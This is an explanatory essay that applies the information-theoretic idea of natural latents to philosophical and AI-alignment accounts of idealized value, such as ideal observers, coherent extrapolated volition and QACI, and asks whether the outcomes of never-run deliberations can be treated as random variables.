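# Natural latents over the outcomes of deliberations that are never run

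## What is a natural latent, and why look for one among deliberations?

People often distinguish what they want now from what they would want after long and careful reflection. Several theories in moral philosophy use that distinction to define what is good, or good for a person, by the conclusions of an improved process of thought. The distinction also raises a factual question. If many people each reflected for a very long time, would one variable underlie their conclusions, or would the conclusions merely overlap in places for unrelated reasons?

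Natural latents make this question precise. A natural latent is a variable that someone could read off each of several quantities separately, and that accounts for everything those quantities have in common. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets out the definition and proves the main theorems about it. Its worked examples are physical and statistical: a gas, a die, a coin, and a process that moves at random between states. The paper does not extend the idea to deliberations.

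In that application, the quantities are the outcomes of separate deliberations. Most of these deliberations will never be run, since nobody is going to spend a thousand years thinking about ethics with perfect information. A never-run deliberation is a specified process of reflection that does not happen, so nobody observes its outcome. Idealized value, written V, is the hypothesized variable that determines what people would conclude after suitable reflection. The question is whether V exists as a natural latent over the outcomes.

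### Measuring what two things share

A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. The result of a coin flip is one: heads or tails, each with probability one half if the coin is fair. Entropy, written H(X), measures in bits how uncertain the value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

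Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once someone knows X. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin behind a door and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the call the listener faces 1 bit of uncertainty, and after it 0.47 bits. The reduction, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the flip and the call:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

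Mutual information is symmetric: the flip reveals as much about the call as the call does about the flip.

How much information two flips of the same coin share depends on what the observer already knows about the coin. If the observer knows the coin is fair, the flips share none. If the bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, a first head raises the probability of a second from one half to two thirds, and the flips share about 0.08 bits. Once the observer learns the bias, the flips no longer share any information, because the first flip helped predict the second only by giving evidence about the bias. The conditional mutual information, I(X1; X2 | Λ), measures the information that two variables X1 and X2 still share when a third variable Λ is known.

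### Mediation and redundancy

The observables, X1, X2 and so on, are the variables we start from. A latent, Λ, is a variable we don't observe directly but introduce to explain the observables. The outcome of a deliberation that is never run would count as an observable in this technical sense, even though nobody will ever see it, provided it has a probability distribution.

A latent satisfies mediation if the observables are independent given the latent. The mediation error m is the information they still share once the latent is known, I(X1; X2 | Λ). Wentworth and Lorell illustrate mediation with many rolls of a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones only by giving information about the bias, so the bias mediates between them.

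A latent is redundant if any one observable is enough to recover it. The redundancy errors r1 and r2 measure, in bits, how uncertain the latent remains given X1 alone and given X2 alone. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. Thermometers in any two regions give nearly the same reading, so temperature is redundant across regions. Given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant regions are close to independent, so temperature also mediates between them. A latent that satisfies both conditions, exactly or within stated errors, is a natural latent.

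A single roll of the die reveals little about its bias, so the bias is not redundant across individual rolls. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables. Each half yields roughly the same estimate of the bias, to limited precision, and the halves are independent given the bias. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds also grow with the number of observables, so two large blocks give a much better bound than a thousand single rolls.

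Either condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is redundant across any observables, because there is nothing to recover. X1 itself always mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. Meeting both conditions is hard, and many distributions have no natural latent. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, an exact natural latent exists if and only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that common value.

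Suppose Ann and Ben each settle two yes-or-no questions, one about cruelty and one about art. They always agree about cruelty, though an outsider cannot predict which way. On art, each in effect tosses a private coin. Each conclusion then has 2 bits of entropy, the two share 1 bit, and the common answer about cruelty is an exact natural latent. If Ben disagreed with Ann about cruelty even once in a thousand cases, there would be only an approximate natural latent. If their conclusions shared no information, a constant would pass both conditions, but V would be empty, and a natural latent is interesting only if it has content.

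### The deterministic and the stochastic form

Researchers use redundancy in two strengths. The deterministic form, which Wentworth and Lorell adopt in their 2025 paper, is the one described so far:

H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for each i

The stochastic form drops the demand that anyone can pin the latent down. Λ need only be independent of one observable given the other, so that once someone knows X1, learning X2 adds almost nothing about Λ, and likewise with the two exchanged:

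I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε

Any latent that meets the deterministic condition also meets the stochastic one, since X2 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than remains once X1 is known. But a latent can meet the stochastic condition without meeting the deterministic one. An example is the temperature of the gas combined with the result of an unrelated coin toss. The toss can't be inferred from either region of gas, so adding it raises the deterministic error by one bit, while the stochastic condition holds as well as before.

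A reader gave a more everyday example in a comment on the 2025 forum post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, yet still does not know the exact temperature. So temperature is a stochastic natural latent here, and its deterministic counterpart is the coarser fact of whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Another reader noted that the example works only if the fogging and the goose pimples change at about the same temperature.

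The two definitions could differ in the same way for deliberations. A person might give liberty an exact weight against security, but her verdict would show only which one she favored. Under the stochastic definition, V could include the exact weight if a second verdict gave no further information about it, whereas under the deterministic definition, V contains only what can be learned from each verdict.

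In the exact case, it is easy to show that the existence of one kind of latent guarantees the other. For approximate latents, the post offered a proof in 2025 that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one of comparable quality does too, but one step was invalid and attempts to repair it failed. The same researchers announced a new proof in August 2026. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that they cared about the result because an earlier draft built on stochastic latents had carried an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. Below, redundancy means the deterministic form unless stated otherwise.

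### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. Suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2, with error m, and a possibly different latent Λ′ is redundant across them, with errors r1 and r2. Then Λ determines Λ′, up to a small remainder:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + r1 + r2

Wentworth and Lorell use a single redundancy error, so their bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For intuition, they treat the mediator as the only channel through which information can pass between X1 and X2. Since Λ′ is fully present in both, it must have gone through the channel, and anyone who can inspect the channel can work out Λ′.

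They prove the theorem with diagrams, but the bound also follows from counting bits. Take someone who knows Λ and wants to know Λ′. If she also learned X1, at most r1 bits of uncertainty would remain. So her present uncertainty is at most r1 plus whatever X1 would teach her about Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ r1 + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ)

Λ′ is also a function of X2, apart from r2 bits. So, given Λ, she can learn at most r2 more bits about Λ′ from X1 than she can learn about X2 from X1. Mediation limits the latter to m bits. Adding the terms gives the bound.

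A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. Any other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator and contains only information that every mediator must contain. It also determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest variable that can be recovered from each observable alone. If two variables are both natural latents over the same observables, each therefore determines the other, like Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature. When the conditions hold only approximately, each leaves a bounded number of bits of uncertainty about the other.

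For deliberations, this would mean that two investigators who each found a natural latent over the same set of outcomes had found the same variable, even if they named it differently. This is not guaranteed if they studied different sets of outcomes.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the batch, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The observables X1 and X2 are the two batches. The mediator Λ is the bias, and it mediates exactly, so m = 0. The redundant variable Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

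Someone with the first batch can compute its median exactly, so r1 = 0. Someone with only the second batch has to guess, but will nearly always be right. For example, if the second batch has 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too. Summing over all possible pairs of head counts, Wentworth and Lorell find a remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. We can check this roughly. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that is about 0.06, and the uncertainty in that case is about one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

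If we use 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about Carol's median, given the coin's bias, at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately halves the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits, a refinement Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. The true value is lower, about 0.04 bits by a normal approximation that is not in their paper.

Carol's median is not a natural latent, however. By the same kind of approximation, the two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, because each batch gives quite a precise estimate of the bias. The median captures a little under 1 of these bits, which leaves a mediation error of almost 3 bits. Agreement among deliberators could be similar. If everyone who reflected for long enough condemned torture, their verdict on torture would be redundant across all of them, but it might be a small part of what their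 conclusions had in common.

### Translation between two observers

Wentworth and Lorell developed the theory of natural latents to work out when one person can be sure of expressing her concepts in another's terms. The difficulty, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two people can make identical predictions with models that are entirely different inside.

Call the two Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of the observables X1 and X2, with latents of their own choosing. The result assumes that both models give every possible pair of values the same probability, that Alice and Bob divide the world into X1 and X2 in the same way, and that each one's latent mediates between X1 and X2. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

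One direction follows from the theorem. Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, so his determines hers. For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell observe that Bob could choose X1 or X2 as his latent, since each mediates trivially. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, so it must be redundant, meaning recoverable from X1 alone and from X2 alone.

Alice's variable is guaranteed to be somewhere in Bob's model, and with enough work the two can find it. His latent may also contain a great deal that hers lacks, such as the position of every molecule in the gas between two thermometers.

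### What this would offer an account of values

The phrase "what we would want on reflection" has long lacked a clear referent. Theorists explain the conclusions of reflective people with different latent variables, such as the weight those people give to welfare, the duties they recognize, or their traits of character, and each theorist can call their own variable our real values. If the phrase means whichever variable the speaker's theory contains, people who use it may be talking about different things, and further reflection by the people they describe would not settle who is right.

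A natural latent over the outcomes of deliberation would not depend on anyone's theory. Suppose the welfare theorist and the duty theorist assign the same probabilities to what people would conclude, and each has a latent variable that accounts for everything the conclusions share. If V is a natural latent, it is a function of either theorist's variable alone. They could still disagree about why V matters and what else is valuable while using the phrase for the same thing. Wentworth and Lorell similarly propose that people can use words in general to denote natural latents. The equivalence of natural latents then guarantees that translation is possible in principle, although the speakers still have to work out which word goes with which variable.

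Wentworth and Lorell also expect, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that many kinds of mind will settle on natural latents unprompted. A mind with limited capacity that predicts some observables from others has reason to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and a mind that must not depend on any single input has reason to track the information that all of them contain. If this holds for values, people from different cultures, or people and AI systems, could each arrive at V and recognize it in the other's terms. The translation theorem still applies only if both parties assign the same probabilities to the conclusions of deliberations that are never run.

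## Which accounts define value by a deliberation that may never happen?

Moral philosophers have defined value by improved reflection, and since 2004 AI researchers have proposed similar definitions as goals for very capable machines. Such an account supplies an observable only if it describes the deliberation in enough detail to give it a definite outcome. We can treat each account as specifying four things: who deliberates, what improves about them, what procedure they follow, and what form their conclusion takes. Most accounts specify one or two of these carefully and leave the rest vague.

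### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). He held that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine every event vividly, has no personal stake or favorites, is calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth gives the observer almost no procedure beyond taking in the facts and reacting. On his analysis, if two ideal observers reacted to the same lie in opposite ways, the lie would be neither right nor wrong.

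Firth's observer has no particular history, which is a problem for anyone looking for V. If idealization turned both Ann and Ben into this one observer, their outcomes would match by construction, and we would learn nothing about either of them from the match.

Ideal-advisor theories appeal to the wants of an improved version of the same person. In 1986 Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a dehydrated traveler who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his body and circumstances would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. For Railton, a person's good consists in what a fully and vividly informed version of him, free of errors in reasoning, would want his actual self to want.

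The improved self is an adviser rather than an example to follow. Michael Smith explained why using the case of a squash player who has just lost and is angry enough to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands, but the angry player might lash out if he did that, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith counts people as fully rational if they have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires more coherent as a set. He also holds that our talk of reasons presupposes that fully rational people would converge on what to want in given circumstances. If they would not, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about, so Smith's theory depends on a factual claim about deliberations that are never run.

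David Lewis's account in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) requires less idealization, since it improves only the person's imagination. For him, something is a value if we would be disposed to want to want it under conditions of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. A woman choosing between two careers would imagine each as fully as she could and then ask which one she wants to want. Because Lewis defines value by what "we" would want to want, what counts as a value depends on who "we" includes.

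### Deliberation as a goal for a machine

These theories appealed to people who wanted to give an AI system a good goal but could not write one down. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommended ideal preference theories as a promising approach.

The most influential proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, where he guesses it is, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has not helped him, because in an important sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition, and he proposes that an AI act on the volition of humankind. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had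 matured further together. The AI would start with knowledge of each person's mind and apply a procedure that Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic" and leaves largely open.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolated volitions to be untidy and suggested three measures of this. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self. The AI would act only where volitions cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. The majority wouldn't always prevail, since a firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent.

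Yudkowsky also wrote that the procedure should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no,'" requiring more agreement before the AI does something than before it refrains. For example, an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, would be a poor reason to fill our lives with it but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it.

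Coherence is similar to redundancy but less strict. A goal could count as coherent even if some people's extrapolated volitions lacked it, as long as those volitions did not strongly oppose it, whereas a redundant variable must be recoverable from every outcome.

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gives a narrower and more exact definition. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would find it, without stating the goal itself. Christiano's process uses a mathematical model of one human brain in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources. The modeled person reflects, for centuries if necessary, and eventually produces a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible world. That function, whatever it turns out to be, is the AI's goal. *Indirect decision theory*, a page on the AI alignment reference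 site Arbital, puts the idea more briefly, defining the utility of a world as how good I would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

The definition specifies a precise answer even if nobody can compute it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares this to defining n as the number of primes below some astronomically large number. Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

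Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, has a person answer a question that, in reality, nobody asked. A real person receives a file on a computer and later writes a reply. The definition concerns what the reply would have been if the file had contained something else. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, build this up in steps:

1. A program splits a mathematical description of the world into the file and everything else.
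2. Another program puts a different question in the file's place, for example a request for a good way of scoring actions, and leaves everything else as it was.
3. The laws of physics carry this altered world forward until the reply appears. The reply carries a signature computed from its own text and from the question, so that the definition can recognize it.
4. The definition reads the reply as mathematics. If the text expresses a function that gives each action a score between 0 and 1, the AI looks for an action with a high score.

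The reply can include instructions to ask further questions, so a short interval could grow into a long inquiry. Because many descriptions of the world and ways of locating the file fit the evidence, the definition assigns weights to many possible replies. Leake and Persson favor descriptions and ways of locating the file that are simple and quick to compute. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, concedes that a way of extracting the file from one world would return garbage in the vast majority of others, and relies on the hope that the successes outweigh the noise. The construction also does nothing to improve the person who answers. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, from Leake's research group, acknowledges that if the people in the interval wanted to maximize diamonds, QACI would deliver diamonds.

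| Account | Who deliberates | What improves | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | A human being with no particular identity | Knowledge, imagination, impartiality, calm | Take in the facts and react | Approval or disapproval |
| Railton's advisor | The person herself | Information and reasoning | Consider her actual situation | What she would want her actual self to want |
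| Lewis's theory | "We" | Imaginative acquaintance | Imagine each option fully | What we would want to want |
| Smith's advisor | Any fully rational person | True beliefs, coherence of desires | Deliberate correctly | What to want in given circumstances |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | All living people | Knowledge, speed of thought, character, company | The "dynamic", largely open | Goals on which volitions cohere |
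| Indirect normativity | One modeled person | Time and resources | Long reflection in a hypothetical environment | A utility function |
| QACI | The person who receives the file | Nothing directly | Answer a substituted question | Text, which the definition reads as scores for actions |

### Whether one person could compare every life

In full-information theories, one improved version of a person acts as an advisor who judges between all the lives she could lead. David Sobel argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that there may be no standpoint from which anyone could do this. To judge how good a life is for the person living it, the advisor needs to know what it is like, and a description may not be enough. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing the alternatives. In Sobel's example, an advisor who remembered decades in a modern city could not experience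 Amish life the way someone who has known nothing else does.

Living the lives one after another doesn't help, because she would remember the earlier lives while living the later ones. Sobel considered wiping her memory between lives and restoring all of it at the end. He doubted that someone who suddenly recovered the memories of so many lives would judge them from a single stable perspective, or even stay sane.

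Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), raised a related problem about character. How a person experiences something depends on her traits, and different lives develop different traits. The same woman might have become a soldier or a nun, and each would notice and care about things the other missed. She could not have both characters at once. If some being did have both, we would have little reason to treat its preferences as hers.

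One good reply is that many copies of the woman could each live one life, keep the character it produced, and then argue or vote. No single mind would then have to hold the experience of every life, but the specification would need a rule for combining the copies' reports, and different rules can give different winners.

A better reply here is to ask a narrower question. Lonnie's advisor has to know about dehydration but not what it is like to be Amish. A person's reflective verdict on a particular question might be definite even if nobody could rank all possible lives. Sobel and Rosati's arguments are therefore a much bigger problem for an output like Christiano's, which must score every possible world, than for a list of verdicts. A verdict about cruelty could be an observable without a complete ranking.

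### Too many ways to idealize

Joe Carlsmith raised a different difficulty in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021). He imagines a robot whose goal of making paperclips is stored in a slot in its software. We could make the robot much better informed and check that the goal had not changed. People have no such slot, only a mass of conflicting beliefs, feelings and habits that idealization is supposed to turn into values. We can't identify the right idealization procedure by checking that it preserved a person's values, because on this view those values are whatever the right procedure would produce.

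Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now thinks of the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. Requiring her idealized self to be fully informed does not obviously settle whether that self has read the novel. If she has to read everything, the order may matter, since she might become an egoist if she read the novel early but remain an altruist if she read it late.

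Carlsmith considers letting the person choose her own procedure, but she may be undecided about that too, and she could choose badly. Defining the procedure as the one she would choose once idealized is circular, because we would first need to know which idealization to use. It isn't enough that the person who comes out of a procedure would approve of it, since skilled brainwashing could pass that test. Carlsmith also can't find a natural stopping point. If his values are whatever ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years, he asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

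Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* tries to exclude the worst cases by proposing a function that takes into account the conditions we would endorse for telling valid arguments from things that merely change our minds. This excludes a pattern of spiraling pixels that hacks the brain. It is less clear how the function treats the novel, since the altruist and the egoist she would become disagree about whether the novel is a valid argument or merely something that changes her mind.

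Modeling the deliberator raises similar questions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of Christiano's modeled brain. But people's capacity to suffer may be part of what grounds their sympathy for others, which is a reason to include hunger. Whoever builds the model has to decide, and centuries of reflection could magnify the effect of the decision.

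Defenders can reply that the differences between procedures may not matter, because every reasonable procedure might reach the same conclusions if it ran for long enough. There is little direct evidence for or against this empirical hypothesis. I find Carlsmith's weaker reply more convincing. He suggests that reflection might settle some questions and leave others open. None of his plausible idealized selves wants to spend life eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they differ on other things. An account of value could accept what they agree on and leave the rest vague.

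A natural latent can accommodate partial agreement, because V need not contain everything a person values. But we can already predict that Carlsmith's selves would refuse to eat bricks. A verdict that an observer can predict with near certainty has almost no entropy, so it would add almost nothing to V. V would have much content only if people agreed, after reflection, on questions whose answers we cannot now predict.

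Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should act only where people's volitions cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* uses the example of people who would all refuse to be turned into paperclips but would never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If volitions failed to cohere on anything, even the paperclips, the designers should suspect that their definition of volition was silly and reconsider it. The page warns against revising the definition a dozen times, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

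The warning also applies to the search for V. If a researcher discards every specification under which people disagree and keeps the first under which they agree, the agreement may reflect how long she searched more than it reflects human values. She needs to fix the specification before she looks at any evidence about its outcomes.

### What the specification has to fix

Suppose we want Ann's conclusion about whether the welfare of people born a thousand years from now matters as much as ours. We could start with Ann as she is on a specified day, with her memories and attitudes intact, and give her a thousand years of healthy life, a specified library, and four copies of herself for company. A lottery sets the order in which she reads the books. We list in advance the kinds of influence that would void the deliberation, such as drugs or images designed to hack the brain, and we say whether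 the egoist novel is in the library. On the last day she answers yes, no or undecided.

Someone could object to any of these details and write a different specification, with ten thousand years, for example, or no copies. Its outcome would be a different observable, so a natural latent found under one specification may not match one found under the other. But even an arbitrary specification defines an outcome, which "what Ann would think if she really understood" may not do.

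The specification also has to cover awkward endings. Ann might refuse to continue after a century, alter herself so that she can never change her mind again, or argue with her copies until the last day without settling anything. If we drop these cases, we keep only the people whom reflection suits, and they may agree more than people in general would. It is safer to count each awkward ending as a separate outcome, so that Ann's observable has perhaps five values instead of three. This doesn't settle whether those values also have probabilities.

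Ben then has to face the same question as Ann, with the same permitted answers. This is easy to overlook in the advisor theories, because each advisor speaks about one person's good. Lonnie's advisor recommends clear fluids for Lonnie, and a healthy traveler's advisor might recommend the milk, even though both advisors may care about the same thing, the traveler's health. To compare the advisors, we would have to ask both about the same case, such as what a dehydrated person should drink.

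## Can the outcome of a deliberation that is never run be a random variable?

In the worked example above, Wentworth and Lorell describe Carol as about to flip her coin, and they calculate every error before the first toss. The errors would be the same if she never flipped it.

A model assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and a variable needs only a value in each of them. Wentworth and Lorell define mediation relative to such a model. So Ann's conclusion after a thousand years of reflection can serve as an observable if some model has a joint distribution over her conclusion and Ben's, which gives a probability for every combination of their answers.

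Suppose Ann and Ben can each only answer yes or no to the question about people born a thousand years from now. One modeler thinks each answer is a toss-up but gives an 80 percent chance that the two will agree, so in her model the answers share 0.28 bits of information. A second modeler also thinks each answer is a toss-up but gives only a 50 percent chance of agreement, so in his model they share none. Both distributions are mathematically sound. V could have some content in the first model and would be empty in the second, so it matters a lot where the probabilities come from and whether different people have reason to use the same ones.

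### Where the probabilities could come from

The simplest source of probabilities is a modeler's own uncertainty. She considers what she knows about Ann, Ben and human psychology, and states how confident she is in each pair of answers. Anyone who can form an opinion can do this, and the only formal requirement is that her probabilities be consistent with one another. The weakness is that very little else constrains them. If a weather forecaster says 80 percent too often, people can discover the error by comparing the forecasts with the weather, but no one will observe what Ann would conclude after a thousand years.

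A causal model gives the probabilities more structure. A patient in a drug trial has one outcome if she takes the drug and another if she does not. Statisticians who follow Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin treat both as variables, called potential outcomes, even though the doctors observe only one. The outcome of a deliberation that is never run is the potential outcome of a treatment that nobody receives.

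Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2000) explains how to compute probabilities for such outcomes. The model consists of equations, which describe how each variable depends on its causes, and of background conditions, whose values are uncertain. For Ann the calculation has three steps:

1. Use what we know about the actual Ann to update the probabilities of the background conditions, such as her temperament and upbringing.
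2. Replace the equation for how she spends her time with the specified program of reflection, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Work out her conclusion under each possible setting of the background conditions. The probabilities of the settings become the probabilities of the conclusions.

Ben's calculation uses the same model, so any background condition that affects both people makes their conclusions dependent. Suppose there is an even chance that humans have a disposition towards impartial concern which long reflection brings out. Each person's answer correctly reflects whether the disposition exists nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. Ann and Ben then agree 82 percent of the time, and their answers share 0.32 bits of information. The disposition mediates exactly between their answers, but it is not very redundant, because either answer alone leaves 0.47 bits of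 uncertainty about it.

The drawback is that someone has to write the equations, and nobody knows which equation turns a thousand years of reading and argument into a verdict. Data on people who have actually reflected only partly constrain that equation and may not determine the joint distribution.

The outcome may also lack a definite value. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis held that "if Ann had reflected, she would have said yes" is true when some world in which she reflects and says yes is more like ours than any world in which she reflects and answers differently. If her answer depends on the lottery that sets her reading order, worlds with different lottery results may resemble ours equally well, and then neither "she would have said yes" nor "she would have said no" is true. Robert Stalnaker's rival theory assumes a single closest world, though it can be indeterminate which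 one that is.

This worry is manageable because a random variable needs a definite value only in each state that the model distinguishes, not in the actual world. We can make the lottery result part of the state, so that Ann's answer is definite once we fix her background conditions and the reading order. If her brain is also subject to real chance, we can say in the model that she would have had a 70 percent chance of answering yes. Lewis accepted counterfactuals of this kind.

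The third source applies when the specification leaves nothing to chance. For example, the definition of Christiano's modeled brain fixes its final output, even though nobody can compute it. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what we know, so it cannot represent the uncertainty of someone who has the definition but lacks the time to work out the answer.

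"Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, offers a theory for this case. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about the outputs of long computations, and revises them over time. The probabilities work like prices in a market where each claim pays 1 if it turns out to be provable. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, it eventually assigns a probability of about one in ten to the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7, and moves to 0 or 1 once it has had time to compute the digit. It can also assign a probability to the claim that Ann's and Ben's modeled runs both end in yes, so it supplies at least an approximate joint distribution.

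Garrabrant and his co-authors prove their guarantees only in the limit of long running times, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also learns from claims that get settled. It can become good at predicting the digits of π because it eventually computes many of them, but a thousand-year deliberation may be too long to compute even once. Still, the theory shows that probabilities for an unfinished computation can be principled, which answers the main objection to treating Christiano's output as a random variable.

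The three sources can be combined. A modeler might use a causal model of reflection, put her own probabilities on the background conditions, and be logically uncertain about what its equations imply because she can't solve them. In each case the distribution exists because someone lacks information.

### An observer who knows every outcome

Consider an observer who could compute what everyone would conclude. For her, Ann's conclusion has an entropy of zero, and so does Ben's. The following inequality limits what any latent could contain:

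H(Λ) ≤ H(X1) + r1

Learning X1 gives at most H(X1) bits of information about Λ and, by definition, leaves r1 bits of uncertainty. If H(X1) and r1 are both zero, Λ also has zero entropy, so it is a constant. An unrelated coin toss would also satisfy the stochastic form of redundancy, but it gives no information about anyone's conclusions.

Temperature has the same feature. An observer who knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas would have no uncertainty for the temperature to explain. Physicists can ignore this observer because none of them knows that much, and for now the same is true of anyone studying reflection. But the latent is relative to a state of limited knowledge, and its content changes as that knowledge improves. Ann and Ben's shared verdict on cruelty carries 1 bit of information for someone with no idea which way it will go, 0.47 bits for a psychologist who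 is 90 percent sure that they will condemn cruelty, and 0.08 bits for one who is 99 percent sure.

This is awkward for an account of value, since V seems to shrink as people learn more about it. When a psychologist is certain of the shared verdict on cruelty, the verdict still exists and she knows its value. But the conditions no longer pick it out, because the theory treats all constants as equivalent, and for her the shared verdict on cruelty, the shared verdict on promises and the number seven are all constants.

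Drawing people at random makes an all-knowing observer uncertain about their conclusions, but the latent is still empty. Suppose she knows every conclusion in a population and draws two people from it independently. She does not know whose conclusions she will get, so each has some entropy. But she learns nothing about the second from the first, because she already knows how common each conclusion is. The two therefore share no information, even if 99 percent of the population agree.

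Anyone searching for V therefore has to state whose knowledge they are assuming. A reasonable choice is someone who knows what can be learned today from psychology and history and has read the specification, but has not run it. Other choices are defensible but would give V a different amount of content.

### Agreement on what nobody sees

Two people with the same amount of knowledge may still assign different probabilities to the outcomes. Translation between Alice and Bob requires them to agree on these probabilities, though their models may differ in other ways.

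For things people see, this requirement is a sensible idealization. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree about which events are possible and watch the same sequence, their predictions about the rest of it will almost certainly converge. Alice and Bob might start with very different opinions about a die, but after ten thousand rolls they will give nearly the same odds on the next one.

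If a deliberation is never run, no observed outcome can bring two modelers' probabilities together. The modeler who expected Ann and Ben to agree 80 percent of the time and the one who expected 50 percent will never see a pair of conclusions, even if they share every book, survey and experiment for the rest of their lives. That evidence may bring their estimates closer, but only through assumptions about how it bears on a thousand years of reflection, and they can disagree about those assumptions too.

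*Natural Latents* proves that its results survive small errors in mediation and redundancy. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a forum post, shows by counterexample that they can fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly, at least on the usual measure of difference.

That measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P and Q are two people's distributions over the same variables, it is

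D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

This is the average number of bits of evidence that an observation would give in favor of P over Q if P were correct. It is zero when P and Q are the same.

### Two observers of reflection

The post's example concerns a communication channel, but it works equally well for deliberations. Suppose Ann and Ben each reflect and then answer the same million yes-or-no questions, so that each outcome is a million bits long. Two observers, Nora and Felix, have no idea which answers to expect. They consider the same two hypotheses:

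- Reflection converges. Ann's and Ben's lists of answers are identical, and every possible list is equally likely.
- Reflection does not converge. The lists are independent, and again every possible list is equally likely.

Nora is almost certain that reflection converges and Felix is almost certain that it doesn't. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion. The divergence between their distributions is roughly 50 bits in either direction, because an outcome that one of them considers typical is about 2⁵⁰ times less probable according to the other. This divergence is small compared with the two million bits of the outcomes.

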